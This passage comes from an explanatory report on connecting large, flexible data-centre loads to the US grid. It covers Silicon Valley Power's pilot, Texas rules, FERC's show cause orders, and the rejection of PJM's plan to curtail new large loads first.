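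The law also sets a minimum fee of $100,000 for studying a large load. It requires developers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, which should make duplicate requests in the queue easier to find.

### Silicon Valley Power's pilot

Silicon Valley Power serves 58 data centers in about 20 square miles. The data centers use 60% of the utility's electricity, according to Schuk's *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand*.

 

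The utility's peak demand is 746 MW, according to director Nico Procos's testimony slides, *AI Energy Impacts* (2026). *From Trilemma to Triumph* (Min, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of about 714 MW and more than 500 MW of new connection requests.

Flexibility can make room for only some of these requests. Average demand in Santa Clara is already 76.6% of the peak, compared with 53% across the areas in the Duke study, so the utility has less idle capacity. The peak is 714 MW and average demand is about 547 MW, so even perfectly flexible new data centers could add only 167 MW on average without raising the peak, a third of what developers have requested. The system may be able to carry somewhat more than its past peak, but most of the new data centers would still need new equipment. Procos told Schuk that the program could "bridge the gap" until that equipment is in place and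 that it probably won't change the utility's long-term plans.

Silicon Valley Power announced the pilot with Emerald AI in April 2026. The first site is a data center that draws several megawatts and runs Nvidia's own AI work. When the utility sends a signal, Emerald AI's Conductor software reduces the less urgent computing. The first phase uses simulated events, such as a forecast heat wave or a sudden lightning strike, according to Construction Dive.

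Procos said the utility wants the new system because it would let operators ask for only the cut they need. If a transmission line fails today, they can disconnect a whole circuit, which might serve three or four data centers and carry 200 MW, when they need to cut only 50 MW. Often, somebody also has to drive to the substation.

They would keep the circuit breaker as a backup. Chris Karwick, the utility's chief operating officer, said that full control of the breaker is "non-negotiable" for any data center that wants a faster connection and more capacity, and that the connection agreement would include it. Anuja Ratnayake, who leads EPRI's flexibility program, said data centers find this very hard to accept because a sudden disconnection could damage expensive hardware. Opening the breaker only after a site fails to respond to a signal would reduce that risk.

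The pilot doesn't yet give anyone a faster connection. Sivaram told Schuk that any data center will be able to opt in and receive more capacity in return for flexibility. The utility's announcement says only that the pilot will "inform planning" for giving growing data centers their next blocks of power sooner. The announcement sets no minimum size, yearly hours of reduced power use or date for firm service, and it describes only Nvidia's site.

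Sivaram, whose company supplies the software, calls this "the nation's first flexible-load interconnection program", which is therefore a generous description. Silicon Valley Power could claim to be early in testing software-controlled data centers for this purpose, but SPP was the first of the three to have an approved service that a developer could use. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of the region around Santa Clara, has a pilot called Flex Connect. It lets larger customers on local distribution lines start in months instead of waiting several years for firm service, according to *PG&E sees rising interest in 'customer-driven' flexible interconnection pilot* (Martucci, 2026). Min and colleagues say such pilots have made limited progress and should expand to high-voltage lines, where AI data centers usually connect.

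### How the programs compare with the alliance's principles

The alliance wants utilities and data centers to agree on obligations before a site connects. SPP and ERCOT come closest to this because their rules include the right to curtail a customer. Silicon Valley Power knows it wants a breaker, but stakeholders told Construction Dive that the industry still lacks a standard binding agreement. In April, EPRI and the Open Compute Project Foundation, which develops shared designs for data center hardware, agreed to work together on standards that could support such an agreement.

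These programs show little of the standardization the alliance wants. A developer with a site in each place would face a threshold of 50 MW in most of SPP's cases, 75 MW in Texas and none yet in Santa Clara, and would receive orders to cut power in three different ways. More versions may follow. *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (Saxena, 2026) reports that FERC's June 2026 orders require six grid operators to address service for customers who can cut demand on request.

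Of the three programs, the one in Texas has gone furthest toward "risk-adjusted" connections by separating firm power from power that ERCOT controls. But none of the three has announced a way for a site to earn more capacity through a record of successful cuts. The Texas process also sorts customers by their financial commitments, which shows whether a project is serious but not whether it will cut its power use on a hot day. Madaeni, who runs the energy company Verse, argues in *Data centers don't need special treatment to get power faster* (2026) that projects with both controllable demand and secure finances should have a clearer path to service.

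The programs differ most from the alliance's proposal on costs. The alliance wants credit for upgrades that flexibility makes unnecessary, but all three programs mainly help customers while they wait for those upgrades. SPP expects participating customers to acquire firm service, ERCOT's notes call for the lines to be built eventually, and Silicon Valley Power is keeping its long-term plans. Other customers therefore shouldn't expect the larger savings that would come from avoiding the upgrades permanently.

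### Operating results

None of the three programs has published results from a data center that connected sooner and then cut its power use in a real shortage. SPP asked for its conditional service to take effect on 1 July 2026, so customers have had only a few months to use it. ERCOT doesn't plan to announce the Batch Zero allocations until April 2027. The Santa Clara pilot began with simulated events at a data center that was already running.

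Demand for these programs is also uncertain. James Kacergis of Terawulf, which is building a 750 MW AI data center, told Construction Dive that customers who want large amounts of grid power can no longer expect it at every hour. But he said it wasn't yet clear how much data center customers would let their power be cut, or for how long.

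## What federal regulators have ordered and rejected

SPP designed its own conditional service and asked FERC to approve it. Most other grid operators had no similar service for flexible data centers, and in October 2025 the federal government began pressing them to offer one.

### The Energy Secretary's proposal

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for national rules on connecting large loads. The secretary can ask FERC to consider a rule, but the commissioners decide whether to adopt it. According to the law firm Foley's summary, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, the proposal covered customers of 20 MW or more and set out 14 principles. Developers would pay standard deposits for studies and a penalty if they withdrew, as power plant developers already do. They would also pay the full cost of the network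 upgrades they needed. A load that agreed to be curtailable would get a faster study.

This was close to what the alliance asked for 11 months later, except that a faster study alone does nothing to shorten construction.

The proposal depended on a disputed legal claim. White & Case notes that FERC had historically declined to regulate how large customers connect to the grid, but Wright's department asserted that FERC had the authority to do so. Companies, states and advocacy groups sent FERC more than 3,500 pages of comments. In April 2026 the commission, which had already ruled on one part of the problem, agreed that reform was urgent but did not yet commit to a national rule.

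### Three services for data centers beside power plants

A data center next to a power plant can take most of its electricity directly from the plant, but it may still need the grid when the plant breaks down. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that PJM's rules didn't specify how much transmission service such a site had to buy, so the companies that own the wires treated developers inconsistently.

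With FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), issued on 18 December, the commission found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable, which is the legal test for making a grid operator change them. PJM already offered a standard firm service, which bills the customer for its whole demand even if the neighboring plant supplies most of it. FERC ordered three additions:

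- **Interim non-firm service** is for a customer that wants the standard firm service and will accept cuts until the necessary upgrades are finished.
- **Firm contract demand** lets a customer reserve a fixed number of megawatts. PJM plans the grid and obtains power plant capacity for that amount, and has no obligation to serve more.
- **Non-firm contract demand** lets a customer use the grid only when it has spare transmission capacity and there is no emergency. The customer pays for transmission as it uses it.

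If the 300 MW data center in the earlier example stood beside a plant that supplied 200 MW, it could reserve 100 MW of firm contract demand. If the plant failed, the data center would have to cut its use by 200 MW rather than draw that power from the grid. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* reports that both contract services require a meter separate from the generator's and equipment that automatically limits the draw.

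A customer on non-firm contract demand pays nothing for power plant capacity, because PJM leaves that load out of its resource adequacy planning. A data center could abuse this by choosing non-firm service when capacity is expensive and returning to firm service when it is cheap, leaving other customers to pay for plants it would later rely on. Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) describes an "anti-toggling" rule to prevent this.

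Customers must still pay for some basic grid functions under all three services. These include keeping frequency steady and restarting the grid after a blackout, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*.

FERC also told PJM to change a rule that lets customers subtract their own generation from the demand they pay for. PJM had written the rule for small loads, such as buildings with rooftop solar panels. If a 300 MW data center used it to avoid paying for the grid, other customers would have to cover the cost of serving the site when its generators failed.

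These services match the temporary and permanent arrangements described earlier. Interim service ends when the upgrades are complete, while contract demand can permanently remove the need for some of them. But FERC ordered all three services for sites that have their own generation. The data center in the original example has no plant next door. It would need 100 MW of firm contract demand and 200 MW of non-firm, and PJM would have to let one customer combine the two.

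On 18 June 2026, FERC returned to the three services in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) reports that FERC set some of the rates and terms and ordered PJM to file further changes.

### What the six orders of June 2026 did

The same day, FERC sent show cause orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, SPP, MISO in the Midwest, and the operators in California, New York and New England. A show cause order opens an investigation on FERC's own initiative, as Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains. The grid operator must justify its existing rules or propose changes. If FERC then finds the rules unjust, it can impose replacements.

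FERC made a preliminary finding that all six operators' tariffs, the official documents that contain their rules and prices, appear to be unjust and unreasonable. FERC named five areas for reform in its fact sheet:

- How customers apply for transmission service and how engineers study their requests.
- How to stop one customer's costs from falling on others, and how to make those costs public.
- How to serve sites that share a connection with a power plant or have their own generation.
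- New transmission services for flexible large loads.
- Studies for power plants that will serve large loads nearby.

In its order to PJM, FERC described flexible large loads as customers that have no power plant next door and are "willing and able" to limit their draw. FERC found that PJM had no service designed for these customers. It told PJM to explain why the three services for sites beside power plants shouldn't also be open to them, both in the interim and permanently. FERC reasoned, much as the alliance does, that flexible service could help customers connect sooner and avoid unnecessary construction, and would charge them according to how they use the grid.

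Some of FERC's evidence came from companies with an interest in the outcome. The commenters it cited on flexibility include Constellation, National Grid, Calibrant, Splight, Verrus and apparently Emerald AI, all of which later joined the alliance. It also cited comments from "AEMA", presumably the alliance's predecessor. But support extended beyond the companies that sell flexibility. State officials in PJM's region and a group of Midwestern state regulators also saw value in it.

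FERC also wanted studies to take account of a site's willingness to limit its draw. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) lists other provisions that FERC asked PJM to add or explain why it didn't need:

- PJM would accept applications at any time, and customers would pay a non-refundable fee and disclose similar requests elsewhere.
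- Engineers would consider technologies that get more out of existing lines, and would have to explain why these wouldn't work before recommending a conventional upgrade.
- Large loads would send PJM hourly forecasts and live data.
- Customers would pay for equipment that lets PJM disconnect them when reliability requires it.

The last item is a federal version of the circuit breaker that Silicon Valley Power considers non-negotiable.

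None of this created a faster connection on its own. Foley points out that the orders did not change any tariff, prescribe a rule that operators had to adopt, or place immediate obligations on customers. A developer in PJM's region could not immediately apply for flexible service. The orders also did not cover areas with no regional grid operator, including much of the Southeast. FERC kept Wright's proposal open in case it decided to act there.

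FERC Commissioner David LaCerte said the commission would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

### Who would pay for the upgrades

FERC was concerned about the cost if a utility built a line for a data center that never opened or used much less power than planned. It suggested a standard agreement under which the customer would cover the costs of serving it and provide financial security. The customer's minimum payment would depend on how many megawatts of transmission service it requested. That could give a flexible data center a reason to request fewer megawatts of firm service, although the final rules would have to specify how non-firm megawatts count toward the minimum.

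Ratepayer advocates from five states said the PJM order fell short because it didn't address how to divide the cost of network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). A payment guarantee protects other customers if a data center fails to open, but it doesn't necessarily change how PJM divides the cost of a large regional line among utilities. Customers elsewhere might still pay for a line that data centers made necessary.

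FERC left it to the states to divide a utility's costs among its retail customers. A federal rule could therefore set the right charge for a utility without ensuring that its data centers pay the right amount.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM also had a supply problem that better transmission studies could not solve. Its latest capacity auction had not secured enough supply, and PJM had no clear right to turn new customers away. Its independent market monitor had filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM could deny service to large loads it couldn't reliably serve. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that FERC rejected the complaint in March.

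PJM considered connecting these customers and cutting their power first in a shortage. In a June version of the plan, however, PJM (2026) dropped compulsory cuts because stakeholders doubted its authority to order them and because it wanted to avoid long lawsuits. Instead, it proposed a public registry of large loads. States would use the registry to decide which customers to cut first, and utilities could volunteer for a program that required cuts within ten minutes. PJM warned that if states did nothing, homes might suffer a disproportionate share of the outages.

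A month later, PJM's board chose a stricter approach. It faced a forecast of about 70 GW of new large-load demand by 2038, after roughly 15 GW of power plant retirements since 2022, according to National Law Review's *PJM's Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). Most stakeholders had backed a voluntary plan to buy new supply, but the board said in its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) that such a plan gave too little assurance that anyone would buy enough.

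PJM (2026) filed the resulting proposal, Interim Resource Adequacy Service, on 13 August. It would have applied to customers of 50 MW or more that began service after 1 June 2027, and to expansions that took a site over that size. A customer could avoid the cuts if it brought enough new power plant capacity to cover its peak demand, or if PJM's separate emergency purchase of new supply covered its needs.

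The capacity had to be new, so a contract with an existing plant would have counted only if the plant added output. Under PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), a data center that contracted for a future plant would have remained subject to cuts until that plant was running. Power plants often take longer to build than data centers, so many customers that arranged their own supply would initially still have been the first to be cut.

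Suppose the 300 MW data center brought new capacity that PJM counted as covering 180 MW of its peak. The other 120 MW would have been subject to early cuts, in the following order:

1. PJM would forecast that it might run short of reserves or risk an outage that could spread across the grid.
2. It would tell each affected utility how many megawatts to cut.
3. The utility would have new large loads without enough supply reduce their draw or switch to backup generators.
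4. If that wasn't enough, PJM would call on customers in its existing demand response programs, and later take stronger measures. Forced outages for other customers would come last.

According to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, the new loads could have been cut before PJM used its existing pre-emergency demand response. The loads could have received credit for reducing their use, and states and utilities would have decided how to divide the cost among retail customers.

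The plan also changed the capacity market, starting with the 2029/30 auction. According to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), PJM would calculate how much capacity to buy without counting new large loads that brought no supply. This would have held down capacity prices for other customers. In June, however, PJM had wanted to keep large loads in the auctions because higher prices encourage investment in new plants. The August plan offered more protection from high prices than the June position and relied more on data centers to bring their own supply.

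### Why FERC rejected most of the plan

PJM tried to stay within federal authority by proposing to tell each utility, rather than the data centers, how many megawatts to cut. The states would oversee retail contracts and how costs are divided. PJM also compared its plan to the conditional service FERC had approved for SPP.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads on 9 October, 57 days after the filing. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, it did so because the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter, quotes the commission's objection that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed."

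That objection is convincing. PJM would have told the utility only how much power to cut, but PJM's rules would have determined which customers the utility cut. A state that preferred to pay factories to reduce their use, or to spread the cuts among all large customers, would have had little freedom to do so.

Federal law allows a grid operator to treat customers differently if there is a good reason. PJM argued that new large loads were a separate class because their growth helped cause the shortage, and they could avoid the cuts by providing supply. The plan would have applied only in years when these loads left the region short of capacity.

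PJM's plan could have treated two nearly identical data centers differently. One that opened in May 2027 would have avoided the early cuts, while one that opened in July would not, although a megawatt saved at either site would help the grid equally. PJM also left out areas where utilities arrange their own supply instead of buying it in the auction. PJM had reasons for these distinctions, but drawing them made the plan easier to challenge.

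FERC accepted the 50 MW definition of a large load and the registry, which took effect on 12 October. The registry should help PJM and the states see where new demand will appear and which sites have backup power, but it doesn't give them a new right to cut that demand. PJM can file a revised plan.

### Compulsory cuts and the alliance's bargain

PJM's plan and the alliance's proposal both rely on data centers cutting their power use, but they would give customers different choices.

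| | PJM's rejected plan | The alliance's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | New large loads without enough new supply | Data centers that volunteer |
| What they get | Service before the region has enough power plants, with possible credit for cuts | A faster and larger grid connection |
| When they cut | Mainly in regional supply emergencies | Under agreed conditions, which can include an overloaded local line |
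| How they avoid cuts | Bring new supply | Wait for firm service |

The PJM plan would have done little for a data center waiting for a transformer. Like the emergency duty in Texas, it would not have relieved an overloaded local line on days when the region had plenty of power.

The October ruling mainly leaves it to the states to set mandatory rules on whose power is cut first, as SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) also indicates. A state could require new data centers to accept cuts as a condition of retail service, much as Texas has done for emergencies. But a data center in one state can add to a shortage across the PJM region. If only a few states act, their data centers' cuts would also benefit customers in states without a rule.

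The ruling doesn't prevent voluntary flexible service, which FERC had asked for in June, and FERC had approved SPP's version. Under voluntary service, a customer chooses conditional service in return for earlier access to the grid, whereas PJM would have assigned its new class of customers a place in the emergency sequence whether they wanted it or not.

Voluntary service still needs both federal and state permission. A utility or another electricity supplier usually buys transmission service from PJM, then serves the data center under a retail contract. If the state allows only firm retail service, data centers there might be unable to use a federal non-firm option.

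The ruling also reduces the pressure on data centers to volunteer for power cuts. If PJM's plan had taken effect, a data center without its own supply would have needed to prepare for cuts anyway. Without the plan, PJM's rules don't require a new data center with firm service to cut its power use before other customers do, so its incentive to become flexible has to be an earlier connection or lower charges.

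Lower charges could be a substantial incentive. Gayed gives the latest capacity price as $325 per megawatt per day. PJM needs 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, so avoiding the charge on 200 MW would save about $22 million a year. That is twice the $11 million in computing revenue the example site would lose during curtailment. But under non-firm contract demand, the site might have to cut its power use for more hours than the example assumes, and it would still need batteries or generators to keep its most important computers running.

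Gayed argues that private contracts are a better answer to the shortage than compulsory cuts. In October, Google agreed to buy the output of 890 MW of nuclear capacity that Constellation will add by upgrading existing plants. The deal shows that a large technology company can pay for new supply without an order from PJM. But the first upgrade is due by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032, so most of the new power could arrive after the 2028/29 shortage. In the meantime, PJM will need either other new supply or customers who can cut their use.

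### The filings of 16 November

FERC's June orders gave the grid operators 60 days to respond and allowed them to request up to 90 more while they developed their own proposals. With the full extension, the deadline fell in mid-November, when several operators filed major changes. Operators can file their own proposals under a different part of the law, which lets FERC accept a reasonable plan even if it would have designed a different one.

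Five grid operators submitted extensive tariff reforms to FERC (Patel, 2026). According to Howland, PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in one year, while other operators focused on flexibility, rules for bringing new supply, and making costs public. The operators started from different positions, as the table shows.

| Grid operator | Flexible service | Study process | Costs |
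|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | FERC asked it to consider extending its three new services to flexible loads | PJM proposed one year for loads and plants together; FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for loads | FERC asked for a standard payment agreement and public cost data |
| SPP | Already has conditional service for up to seven years | Already has a 90-day study for qualifying projects | FERC wanted stronger protection against shifting costs |
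| MISO, New York and New England | FERC asked for services that reflect a customer's ability to limit its draw | FERC asked for clear application and study rules | FERC asked for a standard payment agreement and more public information |
| California | Same request, but the operator doesn't sell the traditional transmission services used elsewhere | Same as above | Same as above |

PJM's one-year study is at least four times as long as the limit FERC suggested. Studying a data center and a nearby new power plant together can save time later if the plant makes an upgrade unnecessary. But SPP says it can evaluate load, lines and plants together in 90 days for projects that qualify. PJM's region is larger and more crowded, which may justify a longer study, but perhaps not a full year for a data center whose flexible load needs no new line.

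A single yearly review could also conflict with FERC's suggestion that customers be able to apply at any time. If PJM accepts applications all year but starts the study only once a year, a developer that misses the start could wait almost two years for a result. That delay would remove much of the benefit of a flexible connection, even if the study found the site needed no upgrades.

Under FERC's June schedule, other parties have 30 days to comment on the operators' responses, so the comment period would end on 16 December 2026. FERC normally has 60 days to act on proposals that operators filed under their own authority, so the first decisions could come by mid-January 2027. It can also accept a proposal but delay it to examine the details. FERC did this in September with PJM's emergency purchase of new supply, which it suspended until 28 February 2027 while it considers who should pay.

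Even if FERC approves a flexible service in January, developers may have to wait to use it. FERC told operators to allow time for existing negotiations to finish, and utilities may need state approval for matching retail contracts. A developer that wants a conditional connection in PJM therefore needs to start working with its utility and state regulators before the federal rules are final.
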